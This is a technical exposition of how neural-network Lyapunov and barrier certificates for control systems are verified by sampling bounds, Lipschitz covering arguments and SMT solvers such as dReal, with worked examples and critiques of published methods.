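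Convexity limits how many samples determine the solution. In a convex problem with v + 1 unknowns (the parameters and μ) and a unique solution, at most v + 1 samples determine it, and removing any of the others changes nothing. If the solution violates the constraint at a newly drawn state, adding that state changes the solution, so the new state is one of the few that determine the new solution. All N + 1 states come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last one is among those few is therefore at most (v + 1)/(N + 1). This chance is an average over all possible draws, and the theorem strengthens the result to a statement that holds with confidence 1 − β.

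For the quadratic V above, with ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires about 214,000 samples and the simpler formula gives 356,000. A quadratic in ten state variables has 55 coefficients, so the simpler formula gives 1.4 million samples. The state dimension affects the number of samples here only because it adds coefficients.

A neural network's inequalities are generally not convex in its weights, so no such limit is available in advance. A crude substitute is to count the possible networks. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,417 adjustable numbers. If each takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^141,344 such networks. Dividing β by that count makes the zero-failure bound hold for all of them at once, whatever the training method, but raises N to about 980 million. A finer measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of samples that a family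 of functions can divide into passes and failures in every possible way. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the VC dimension admits more general certificates than the scenario approach but typically needs more samples.

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) base their guarantee on compression instead of convexity. A compression set is a subset of the samples from which the same training algorithm returns the same network. If 20 samples out of 1,000 are enough to reproduce the network, the other 980 resemble fresh tests that it has passed. The engineer learns the size of the set only after training, and a smaller set gives a smaller ε. The training algorithm must also satisfy some conditions, one of which is that if a subset fails to reproduce the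 result of a larger set, it must also fail to reproduce the result of that larger set with another sample added.

### What a bound over states leaves open

All of these bounds limit the probability of the violating region without locating it, so the engineer cannot exclude it. It may lie next to the equilibrium. Samari and colleagues warn that rare but critical violations remain possible, and that ε reaches zero only as N goes to infinity. A spike one tenth as wide as the one in the three-ReLU example would violate the decrease condition on about 0.0014% of the domain, and a test with 138,000 samples would miss it about 14% of the time. The resulting claim that violations have probability at most 10⁻⁴ would be true, but trajectories from a fifth of all starting states would never reach zero.

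A bound for one random state also differs from a bound for a trajectory. A controller that acts 100 times a second visits 360,000 states in an hour. If each were an independent draw with a violation probability of 10⁻⁴, the system would be in the violating region 36 times an hour on average. Successive states are not independent, so the true number could be far smaller or larger. If the state had the sampling distribution at every step, the chance of a visit within T steps would be at most Tε. But a stabilising controller does not preserve a uniform distribution, because it gathers states near the equilibrium.

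Wu and colleagues address random disturbances by looking only one step ahead. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe set's states, by volume, have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying in the set at the next step. They propose applying this repeatedly while the system runs, and they acknowledge that it does not cover every possible trajectory. The probability that the system is in a state outside this fraction changes as it moves, and can be much larger than α₁ if trajectories collect in those states.

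The states encountered in operation may also follow a different distribution from the sampled states. Suppose an engineer samples ten state variables uniformly from a box, but in operation the state is uniform over a smaller box inside it, with sides half as long. The smaller box has 1/1,024 of the volume, so a violating region with probability 10⁻⁴ under sampling can have a probability of up to about 0.1 in operation. With twenty variables the factor is about a million, and the violating region could cover the entire smaller box. The state dimension therefore affects the guarantee in operation, although it does not appear in the formula for N.

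When a test finds a violation, the engineer usually adds it to the training data, retrains and tests again. If the second test reuses the states from the first, the new candidate depends on them, and the bound for a fixed candidate no longer applies. States found by gradient search cannot count towards N either, because they are not independent draws. The bound applies again if each round draws fresh samples and β is divided among the rounds. Ten rounds at 10⁻⁷ each need about 161,000 samples per round, compared with 138,000 for a single test at 10⁻⁶.

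Published work does not always meet these requirements. Wu and colleagues question an earlier guarantee that used the full β at each of several stages, which could make the overall chance of error exceed β. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), the same group raises a related doubt about several other papers, because a bound that holds for each fixed certificate does not automatically hold for one chosen using the data.

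### Guarantees over whole runs

An engineer can sample whole runs instead of single states, which avoids having to infer how trajectories behave from checks on individual states. For each sample, they draw a starting state at random, let the closed loop run for T steps, and record whether the run failed. The zero-failure bound applies unchanged, but ε is now the chance that a new run from the same starting distribution fails. Sampling runs can make faults much easier to find. The false equilibrium in the three-ReLU example traps runs from about a fifth of starting states, so 63 accurate and sufficiently long runs would expose it with probability 99.9999%, however narrow the spike.

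Runs of length T give no direct evidence about step T + 1. In the barrier example with the outward drift, runs of 100 revolutions all looked safe, but the first failures came after 200. Convergence is a claim about unlimited time, so finite runs can test only a weaker version, such as reaching a small set around the equilibrium by step T. In continuous time, the data also omit what happens between recordings. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, account for this by requiring an extra margin, which they calculate from Lipschitz constants and the longest interval between recordings.

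In the discrete-time study, Rickard and colleagues trained networks as certificates for three properties: reaching a goal set, avoiding an unsafe set, and doing both. Their safety certificate V must be at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. V may rise along a run, but each step must add less than 1/T of the difference between its lowest value in the unsafe set and its highest value in the starting set, so after T steps V is still too low for the state to be unsafe.

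The training algorithm keeps a list of runs and normally follows the gradient for the worst run on the list. It adds another run only if that run's loss is at least as large and its gradient does not point in a broadly similar direction. At the end, the list forms a compression set. If the loss is still too high, the algorithm discards the listed runs and trains again on the rest, but the discarded runs still count towards the size of the compression set.

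Each experiment used 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵, and the researchers repeated it five times with new samples. For the main test system, each run lasted 100 steps. They compared the certificate's bound with the bound from a simpler method that checks each run directly for the desired property, without producing a certificate.

| System and property | Bound on a new run violating the certificate's conditions | Bound on a new run failing, by direct check |
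|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, reach the goal | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Two state variables, stay safe | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Two state variables, both | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Eight state variables, stay safe | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Two state variables, larger unsafe set | 0.387 | 0.038 |

0.011 is the zero-failure bound for 1,000 runs. The eight-variable system has a lower certificate bound than the two-variable one. This fits the theory, because the bound depends on the size of the compression set, not the dimension. For the first three rows, the researchers tested the certificates on additional runs and found no violations, so the true risks are probably well below the bounds.

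The last row is less encouraging. About 1.3% of runs entered the larger unsafe set. The direct check gave a bound three times that rate, but the certificate's bound was thirty times that rate. The algorithm had to discard many runs to find a certificate that fitted the rest. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate because it could later help in designing a controller. With 1,000 more runs, someone could also freeze the trained network and test it on them. If all of them passed, its bound would fall to 0.011 as well.

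The bounds do not cover the signs of V on the starting and unsafe sets, because those signs do not depend on the runs. The training program checks the signs only at densely spaced points. In the terms used here, that part of the certificate is therefore just numerically valid unless another method proves it.

Randomness can also come from the disturbances alone. Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the dynamics are known but the distribution of disturbances is not. They sample disturbances and require the barrier inequality to hold at every state for each sample. Their guarantee therefore applies to each starting state separately, rather than to a randomly chosen one.

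Conformal prediction gives similar bounds by ranking runs. The engineer scores each of N calibration runs, for example by how close it came to an obstacle, with higher scores for closer approaches. If a new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely, its score exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(N + 1). For 1,000 runs that is about 0.001, far below the 0.011 above. But the smaller figure is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the probability may be higher for the particular set drawn. Samari and colleagues note that some variants give guarantees that hold with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set. With the highest score as the threshold and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, the bound is again 0.011.

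### The failure rates that safety-critical systems need

A bound of 0.011 still allows about one run in 90 to fail. Aviation regulations deal with much rarer failures. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) as one that is not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the fleet would have an expected 0.09 failures in that time.

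Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing can establish such rates. They took a requirement of at most one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour missions, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If software just meets this requirement, testers who run ten copies at once must wait 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they must wait 114 years. Even if no failures occur, the zero-failure bound requires 13.8 billion missions for ε = 10⁻⁹ per mission and β = 10⁻⁶.

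Butler and Finelli considered whether faster testing could help. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to expect a failure from a program that fails at the required rate. But flight controllers receive ten or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually need more computation per input. Testers also have to check whether each output is correct.

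For a simple closed loop, fast simulation weakens this part of the argument. At ten control steps a second, 13.8 billion missions contain about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps. If each step takes a microsecond to simulate, 1,000 processors could finish in about 58 days. The resulting bound, however, applies only to the simulator. Engineers would still need billions of real missions to show by testing that the real aircraft departs dangerously from the simulator less than once in a billion missions.

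Repairing software may not make it reliable any faster than tests can confirm its reliability. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first six bugs. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years of real-time testing. Retraining a controller on its counterexamples faces the same difficulty, because the remaining failures take longer to find by random testing as they become rarer.

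Redundancy could help if separately written programs failed independently, since the probability of a joint failure would then be tiny. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli conclude that one would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable system.

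*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a way around this obstacle for a system with two channels that fails only if both do. Channel A is complex, and testing can bound its probability of failure on a given demand. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it has no faults. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not affect the chance that A fails on a given demand. The system's failure probability is therefore at most A's failure probability multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁷. Testing has to support only the first number, because the second can rest on a proof and an assessment of how likely the proof is to be wrong. However, an assessor is uncertain about both numbers, and the same mistaken assumption could make both too low.

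Other replies concern how much testing can contribute at less extreme rates. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he

argues, merely following a standard can miss opportunities to reduce risk. The international standard IEC 61508 takes a similar middle position, as Daniels and Tudor report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. It highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the safety of software at the standard's most demanding level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

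In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalls that Bev Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight. Strigini suggests that a formal probabilistic argument can often rescue an outlandish claim by making it more modest and showing what evidence it still needs. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs, with 99% confidence, needs about 46,000 independent runs without a failure.

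## Turning samples into a proof with a bound on change

Random samples can miss a small violating region because the calculation places no limit on how much the decrease expression changes between them. If an engineer can also prove an upper limit on how fast that expression changes, finitely many samples are enough to prove the condition at every state.

### The covering argument

Let g(x) be the quantity that must be negative, which is ∇V(x)·f(x) in continuous time or V(F(x)) − V(x) in discrete time. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, so |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Suppose also that every state in the region is within distance r of a sample. If g is below −Lr at every sample, then g is negative throughout the region.

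To prove this, take any state x and a sample xᵢ within r of it. Then

g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ < −Lr + Lr = 0.

The argument involves no probability, so the samples can form a regular grid.

Conversely, if the region is closed and bounded and leaves out the equilibrium, a valid V always passes the test on a fine enough grid. On such a region, a continuous g that is negative everywhere has a largest value −β < 0, so any grid with r < β/L passes. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, prove a version of this equivalence for systems whose equations are unknown. When the test fails, either V is invalid or the grid is too coarse. A sample with g ≥ 0 shows that V is invalid. Otherwise, the engineer has to refine the grid.

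### Where L comes from

In continuous time, g is a product of two changing quantities, the slope of V and the velocity. Its change between two states splits into two parts:

g(x) − g(y) = ∇V(x)·(f(x) − f(y)) + (∇V(x) − ∇V(y))·f(y).

Let M_V be the largest length of ∇V in the region, L_f the Lipschitz constant of f, H_V the Lipschitz constant of ∇V (a limit on the curvature of V), and M_f the highest speed. Then

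L = M_V·L_f + H_V·M_f

is a valid constant. The controller enters through L_f. If C_x and C_u limit how fast the velocity changes with the state and with the command, and the controller has Lipschitz constant L_π, then L_f is at most C_x + C_u·L_π. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build L in this way and add terms for disturbances. In discrete time the curvature of V does not matter, and M_V·(L_F + 1) is enough, where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of F.

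The constants for the physical system come from its equations. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer of a neural network can stretch a distance gives a constant for the network, usually an overestimate. In the three-ReLU example, adding up the sizes of the weights gives a slope of at most 1 + 705 + 1,410 + 705 = 2,821 for u, although the steepest slope is 706. With V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, M_V = 2, H_V = 2 and M_f = 1, so L is at most 2 × 2,821 + 2 × 1 = 5,644. The true L is about 857, the steepest slope of g, which occurs just before x = 0.606. An overestimate requires more samples than necessary but cannot produce a false proof.

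### The number of samples

On a grid with spacing s in n dimensions, the state farthest from any sample is half a diagonal away, so r = s√n/2. For a box from −1 to 1 along every axis and a spacing of 0.01, this gives:

| State variables | Grid points | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 40,401 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 8.1 million | 0.0087 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 0.0122 |

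A computer that evaluates a million states per second would need about two years for the six-dimensional grid. If L were twice as large, r would have to be half as large, and the same computer would need more than 130 years.

### Estimating L from the samples

In the three-ReLU example, the grid with spacing 0.01 has r = 0.005. With L = 857, the test requires g to be below −4.28 at every sample. But g is never below −2, so the test fails at all 201 grid states. The claim is false, so the test should fail, and it does so even though no grid state lies in the spike.

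Now suppose the engineer cannot see the formula for u and estimates L from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid values. These values all lie on the curve −2x², and the steepest slope, between x = 0.99 and x = 1, has magnitude 3.98. The threshold becomes −3.98 × 0.005 = −0.0199, and every grid state with |x| ≥ 0.1 passes. The engineer would wrongly conclude that V decreases at every state with |x| ≥ 0.1, including the false equilibrium at x = 0.605142.

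The estimate fails because it comes from the same samples that missed the spike. The slope between two samples is only a lower bound on L, so samples can disprove a proposed Lipschitz constant but not prove one. Doubling the estimate would not help here, since the true value is more than 200 times larger. Random pairs of states do little better than the grid, because only about one pair in four million has both states on the steep falling side of the spike. Some statistical methods provide guarantees for an estimated constant, but only under a further assumption about the function.

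Published work sometimes treats estimates as bounds. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, study railways where several substations feed one continuous overhead line and may fail to resynchronise after a fault. They train a neural V and require dV/dt to be below −L_V(1 + L_f)h at every point of a mesh, where h corresponds to r. They report training up to 12 times faster than with SMT-based methods, and they describe a five-substation system as certified. However, they compute L_f from the slope of the dynamics at the equilibrium alone, and their L_V is the steepest gradient of V among the mesh points. For the three-ReLU example, this method gives L_f = 1, L_V = 2 and a threshold of −0.02, so every grid state beyond 0.1 passes, as before.

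The formula has a second problem, which exact constants would not fix. Like the discrete-time bound it resembles, it has no term for the curvature of V. For dx/dt = −10x with V = x², it gives a bound of 2 × (1 + 10) = 22, but the slope of dV/dt = −20x² reaches 40 in magnitude at the ends of the interval. In the terms used here, these certificates are numerically valid but not formally proven. A proof may be feasible, since the power flows in the model are sums of cosines, whose slopes are easy to bound, and the network's weights give bounds on the slope and curvature of V. The proved constants would probably be larger and require a finer mesh, which could reduce the reported speed-up.

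### Fewer samples where the margin is wide

A uniform grid wastes samples, because its spacing has to suit the worst place in the region. Hsieh and colleagues let the density vary. They assume that the engineer can evaluate f at any state and has a Lipschitz constant for it, but has no formula for it. V does have a formula, so only f needs a bound on its change. For a sample xᵢ and any other state x,

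∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f(xᵢ) + ‖∇V(x)‖·L_f·‖x − xᵢ‖.

Everything on the right is known, so a solver can check whether it is negative throughout a small region.

Their program joins the samples into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. For each triangle, it uses an SMT solver to search for a state at which the right-hand side is non-negative for every corner. If none exists, V decreases throughout the triangle, because at each state the right-hand side is negative for at least one corner. If the solver finds such a state, the program evaluates f there. If V does not decrease at that state, the candidate is refuted. Otherwise, the program adds the state as a new corner, making the triangles around it smaller. The program can also use a smaller Lipschitz constant in triangles where the dynamics vary less.

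Hsieh and colleagues tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system with two state variables. An earlier method used a grid of 3,000 by 3,000 states, or 9 million samples. Their method needed fewer than 500, and its largest triangle was about 25 times as wide as its smallest. The comparison is rough because the earlier method was also designed to find controllers.

The reduction in samples depends on L. For a pendulum with a neural network controller, the Lipschitz constant was 12,752 because the controller reacts very rapidly. The program stopped after 78,182 samples without a proof, although a separate check using the system's equations confirmed that V was valid. The size of the region matters too. On another system with two state variables, 96 samples were enough for a disc of radius 1 with a small hole around the equilibrium. A radius of 5 took 116,843 samples, and at a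 radius of 10 the program passed its limit of 500,000 without a proof, even though V was again valid. In these experiments, the Lipschitz constants came mostly from the derivatives of known equations. For a true black box, someone would have to supply the constant from other knowledge.

For barrier functions, the margin is naturally wider deep inside the safe set than near its edge. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a rule for spacing the samples. With h non-negative on the safe set, they want to prove

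h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − a)h(x)

at every state of the set, for some a between 0 and 1. At the samples they check a stricter condition, h(F(xᵢ)) ≥ (1 − b)h(xᵢ) + δ, with b no larger than a. In a layer of the set where h is at least c, the check is a proof if every state lies within

r = (δ + (a − b)c) / (L_h·L_F + (1 − a)L_h)

of a sample in that layer, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. Near the edge c is almost zero, and only δ provides a margin. Further in, c adds to it.

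In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example with two state variables, a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. The formula then allows r to grow from about 0.0034 near the edge to about 0.042 in the innermost of 32 layers, which reduces the number of samples from 2.79 million to 274,000. But for closed loops whose controller solves an optimisation problem at each step, they suggest estimating L_F from sampled pairs of states, and they acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound. The sample-efficient check is not yet a proof when it uses this estimate.

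### Why the margin vanishes at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium the velocity is zero, so g(0) = 0, which is never below −Lr. At nearby states g is also close to zero, which leaves almost no margin. For example, if dx/dt = −x and V = x², then g = −2x², and L = 4 on the interval from −1 to 1. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the decrease condition can be proved only where |x| is greater than about 0.1. Extending the proof inwards to 0.01 requires a spacing of 0.0001, and extending it to 0.001 requires 0.000001, or about 2 million samples. No finite grid of this kind can extend the proof to zero, so the proof has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

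Most of those samples are unnecessary, because g also changes more slowly near the equilibrium. Its slope at x is −4x, so a cell that extends v on either side of a positive x has a local Lipschitz constant of 4(x + v). The covering argument works there if 4(x + v)v < 2x², which allows v to be as large as 0.36x. The width of a cell can therefore be proportional to its distance from zero. Nine cells on each side cover everything between 0.001 and 1, so 18 samples replace 2 million. Making the excluded neighbourhood ten times smaller adds about three cells on each side.

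In *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026) obtain the same logarithmic growth from samples of trajectories. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, a recurrent one may rise for a while, as long as trajectories that leave a sublevel set return to it within a fixed time. A Lipschitz constant limits how far they can move away before they return. The researchers prove that, for an exponentially stable system, even the distance from the equilibrium satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the conditions, which removes the need to search for V.

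To certify convergence from a ball of radius R to a small ball of radius ε in d dimensions, they need a number of trajectories proportional to M^d·log(R/ε). They compare this with the method of *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, whose requirement grows like ε^(−2d). In two dimensions, making ε ten times smaller multiplies that requirement by 10,000, while the method with layers needs only a fixed number of additional trajectories. The number of trajectories still grows exponentially with dimension because of the factor M^d, and M grows as the decay rate being certified approaches the system's true rate.

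### Using slopes and curvature

The basic argument assumes that g rises at its maximum rate in every direction from each sample. If the engineer can also compute the slope of g at the sample, only the change in that slope remains unknown. For a box with midpoint m and half-widths v₁, …, vₙ, a limit H on the second derivatives of g gives

g(x) ≤ g(m) + Σᵢ |∂g/∂xᵢ(m)|·vᵢ + ½H‖v‖².

The uncertain last term shrinks with the square of the box's size. In the example with g = −2x², a single global limit H = 4 allows v to be 0.41x, slightly more than the local Lipschitz constants allowed. One can go further by computing the second derivatives at the midpoint and bounding the third derivatives.

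Wei and colleagues use both steps to verify neural Lyapunov functions. They build V from layers that cannot stretch distances, then scale the output, so V's Lipschitz constant is fixed before training. They also prove bounds on the second and third derivatives of these networks, which grow linearly and quadratically with the number of layers. Their controllers contain ReLUs and have no second derivatives at the kinks, so they expand V and the physical system's equations separately and use only a Lipschitz constant for the controller. Their program splits any box it cannot verify in two.

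For a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables, verifying the decrease condition took more than four hours with Lipschitz constants alone. With the higher-order bounds, it took 13, 29 and 78 seconds for networks V of two, three and four layers. For a pendulum with two state variables, the simpler bounds took about 0.2 seconds instead of 0.7, because computing the extra derivatives took more time than it saved. Verification for a robot arm with eight state variables still took nine and a half hours.

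These runs exclude a ball around the equilibrium and allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For the cart, the ball has radius 0.05, and outside it V must decrease at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ times the distance from the equilibrium. At the edge of the ball, this minimum rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the tolerance. If the program stops because its upper and lower bounds agree to within the tolerance, V might therefore not decrease at some states between 0.05 and 0.1 from the equilibrium. This problem does not arise if the program stops because every remaining box has passed outright. Requiring a decrease rate above the tolerance would prevent it however the program stops.

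### Checks at the corners of triangles

For some simple certificates, checks at a few chosen states come close to a proof. A piecewise-affine V is linear on each triangle of a mesh, so its gradient p is constant there. If f were also linear on the triangle, p·f(x) at any state in it would be a weighted average of the values at the corners. Negative values at all the corners would prove the condition throughout the triangle.

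For curved dynamics, one adds an error term. If B limits the second derivatives of f and the triangle is at most d across, then f differs from the weighted average of its corner values by at most ½Bd². It is therefore enough to check at each corner that

p·f(corner) + ½‖p‖Bd² < 0.

With a suitable norm for p, these conditions are linear in the values of V at the corners. A linear program can then search for V and verify it in the same step. Siegelmann and colleagues list such programs among the established ways to compute Lyapunov functions, and note that the computation these methods require grows exponentially with the dimension.

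The three-ReLU controller is linear between its kinks at 0.604, 0.605 and 0.606, so with V = |x| and corners at −1, 0, 0.604, 0.605, 0.606 and 1, the error term is zero. The check at 0.605 gives dV/dt = +0.1. These six states catch the spike that 201 evenly spaced ones missed because they include the kinks, whose locations can be computed from the network's weights.

Without the spike, the corners −1, 0 and 1 are enough for a proof. The rate dV/dt is −1 at both ends and tends to zero at the equilibrium. At every other state it is an average that gives some weight to −1, so it is negative and the proof extends all the way to the equilibrium. With curved dynamics, the simple error term makes the check fail at the equilibrium corner, and the engineer again has to leave out a small neighbourhood or use a sharper error term near it.

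## Proof by satisfiability solvers

To prove a decrease condition from samples, an engineer must first supply a bound on how fast the decrease expression changes. A satisfiability solver computes its own bounds from the formulas for V and the closed loop as it runs. The engineer asks the solver for a state that violates the conditions, and if the solver determines that none exists, the conditions are proved.

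### The counterexample query

"V falls at every state" means the same as "there is no state at which V fails to fall". An SMT solver can search for a solution of the second kind of statement. Chang and colleagues write the query for a Lyapunov function as

Φ(x) = (x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε) ∧ (V(x) ≤ 0 ∨ ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0),

where x ranges over a bounded region, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The second bracket negates the Lyapunov conditions: it is true wherever V is not positive or does not fall. The first bracket leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, where the solver has trouble. The remaining condition, V(0) = 0, concerns a single state and needs only a calculation.

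If the solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, no state in the region outside the ball satisfies Φ, so V is positive and falling at every such state. To certify a sublevel set, the engineer adds V(x) ≤ c to the query and runs a second query to check whether V(x) ≤ c anywhere on the region's boundary. If both queries return unsat and the ball lies well inside the sublevel set, no trajectory can leave that set.

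### How dReal searches a region

Much of the work on neural Lyapunov functions uses the solver dReal, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. dReal keeps a list of boxes that may still contain a solution, starting with the whole region. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) describes the search as a loop that prunes boxes, splits them, and stops at a tolerance.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² is simple enough to work through by hand. Its derivative is dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴, and the solver searches for an x between 0.1 and 0.9 where dV/dt is at least zero.

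Interval arithmetic replaces x with the range [0.1, 0.9]. The term −2x² then lies between −1.62 and −0.02, and 2x⁴ lies between 0.0002 and 1.3122, so their sum lies between −1.6198 and 1.2922. The true range is only −0.5 to −0.0198. The computed range is wider because the calculation treats the terms separately, as if x could be 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. The solver could have discarded the box at once if the upper end of the computed range had been negative, but it is positive, so the solver keeps the box.

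The solver then uses the query to shrink the box, a step called pruning. A solution must satisfy x² ≤ x⁴. Since x is at most 0.9, x⁴ is at most 0.9⁴, so x is at most 0.9² = 0.81. Since x is at least 0.1, x⁴ must be at least 0.1², so x is at least √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The box is now [0.316, 0.81]. A second round gives [0.562, 0.656]. A third would require x to be at least 0.75 and at most 0.43, so the box is empty and the solver returns unsat.

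When pruning stalls, the solver splits a box in two and treats the halves separately. Splitting alone would also have worked in this example. Repeated halving produces six boxes, from [0.1, 0.3] to [0.85, 0.9], and the enclosure of dV/dt is negative on each.

Suppose the region extends to x = 1 instead. Because dV/dt is zero there, pruning moves the lower end of the box towards 1 but never removes 1 itself. The solver stops when the enclosure of every function in the query is narrower than a tolerance δ, and reports that a box remains.

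Unlike a grid check, this search cannot miss a spike between grid points. The solver discards a box only if the enclosure rules out every state in it, and a correct enclosure never rules out a state that is a solution.

Correct enclosures depend on rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. While building dReal, Gao and colleagues found that a standard C library, in upward rounding mode, gave a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592. Because such errors can make a solver's answers wrong, the researchers turned dReal's steps into a logical proof that a separate program can check. The proof's length is proportional to the number of steps. The checker could not confirm every unsat answer, because it had to prove facts about nonlinear functions on small intervals, and these facts are easy to compute numerically but hard to derive from simple rules.

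### What each answer establishes

No algorithm can decide every query that involves sines. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) avoid this obstacle by loosening the query. The loosened query, called the δ-weakening, replaces every equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ and, in effect, an inequality such as dV/dt ≥ 0 with dV/dt ≥ −δ. A solver is delta-complete if it always correctly returns either unsat, meaning the exact query has no solution, or delta-sat, meaning the loosened query has one. If both are true, it may return either.

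| Answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| unsat | No state in the queried region violates the conditions, so they are proved there |
| sat, from an exact solver | At least one state violates the conditions, so the candidate is false |
| delta-sat | Some state satisfies the loosened query; the exact conditions may be true or false |
| unknown or timeout | Nothing |

After a delta-sat answer, the engineer can put the returned state into the exact formula. If dV/dt is clearly positive there, the counterexample is genuine. If dV/dt is −0.0004 and δ is 0.001, the state is a false alarm, and the engineer still doesn't know whether V falls everywhere else.

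The loosened problem is decidable on a bounded region. The proof resembles the covering argument for Lipschitz functions. Gao and colleagues choose a grid so fine that no function in the query changes by more than δ/4 between a state and a nearby grid point, then evaluate each function at each grid point to within δ/8. If the values at some grid point are close enough to zero, the loosened query has a solution. Otherwise, the exact query has no solution. The grid is finite because the region is bounded.

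dReal must therefore eventually return unsat if, everywhere in the region, V is greater than δ and decreases at a rate greater than δ. A smaller δ lets the solver prove conditions that hold by smaller margins, but requires more splitting.

Gao and colleagues also argue that the delta-sat answer is informative, because a system is hardly safe in practice if a perturbation of size δ would make it unsafe. This argument suits questions such as whether a vehicle can reach a wall. It works less well for Lyapunov functions, because every Lyapunov function comes within δ of violating the required conditions near the equilibrium, however stable the system is.

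### Solvers that reason exactly over polynomials

Z3 and cvc5 are general-purpose SMT solvers that can decide polynomial queries with no tolerance. One method divides the space into cells in which no polynomial in the query changes sign. Testing one state in each cell is then enough for a proof. For example, −2x² + 2x⁴ is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. Its value at x = 0.5 is −0.375, so it is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, right up to the equilibrium at x = 0.

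Exactness can require a lot of computation, since the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. It also limits which formulas a solver can handle. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) chose dReal in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* because Z3 could not handle functions beyond polynomials. The cvc5 solver accepts sines and exponentials, but its methods for them are incomplete, so it may return "unknown". dReal handles sines, exponentials and tanh, the smooth S-shaped function in many neural certificates, as long as each variable has a bounded range.

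An exact solver can still handle a ReLU network with polynomial dynamics, because each unit is linear on either side of its kink. But with 30 units, the solver may have to check up to about a billion combinations of sides. Chang and colleagues used tanh instead because their query contains the slope of V, and a ReLU network has no defined slope at its kinks.

### The trouble at the equilibrium

If V = x² and dV/dt = −2x², then with δ = 0.001 the loosened query is −2x² ≥ −0.001, which holds whenever |x| is at most √0.0005, or about 0.022. V is a valid Lyapunov function, but every state in this interval satisfies the loosened query. Delta-completeness would permit either answer. In practice, dReal cannot return unsat if its region includes zero, because dV/dt is zero there and pruning never eliminates the box containing it. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the bound on |x| to about 0.0007 but does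 not remove the interval.

The simplest response is to exclude a neighbourhood of the origin, as the first bracket of Φ does. In this example, excluding every state with |x| below 0.023 guarantees an unsat answer, given enough time. A smaller exclusion may also succeed.

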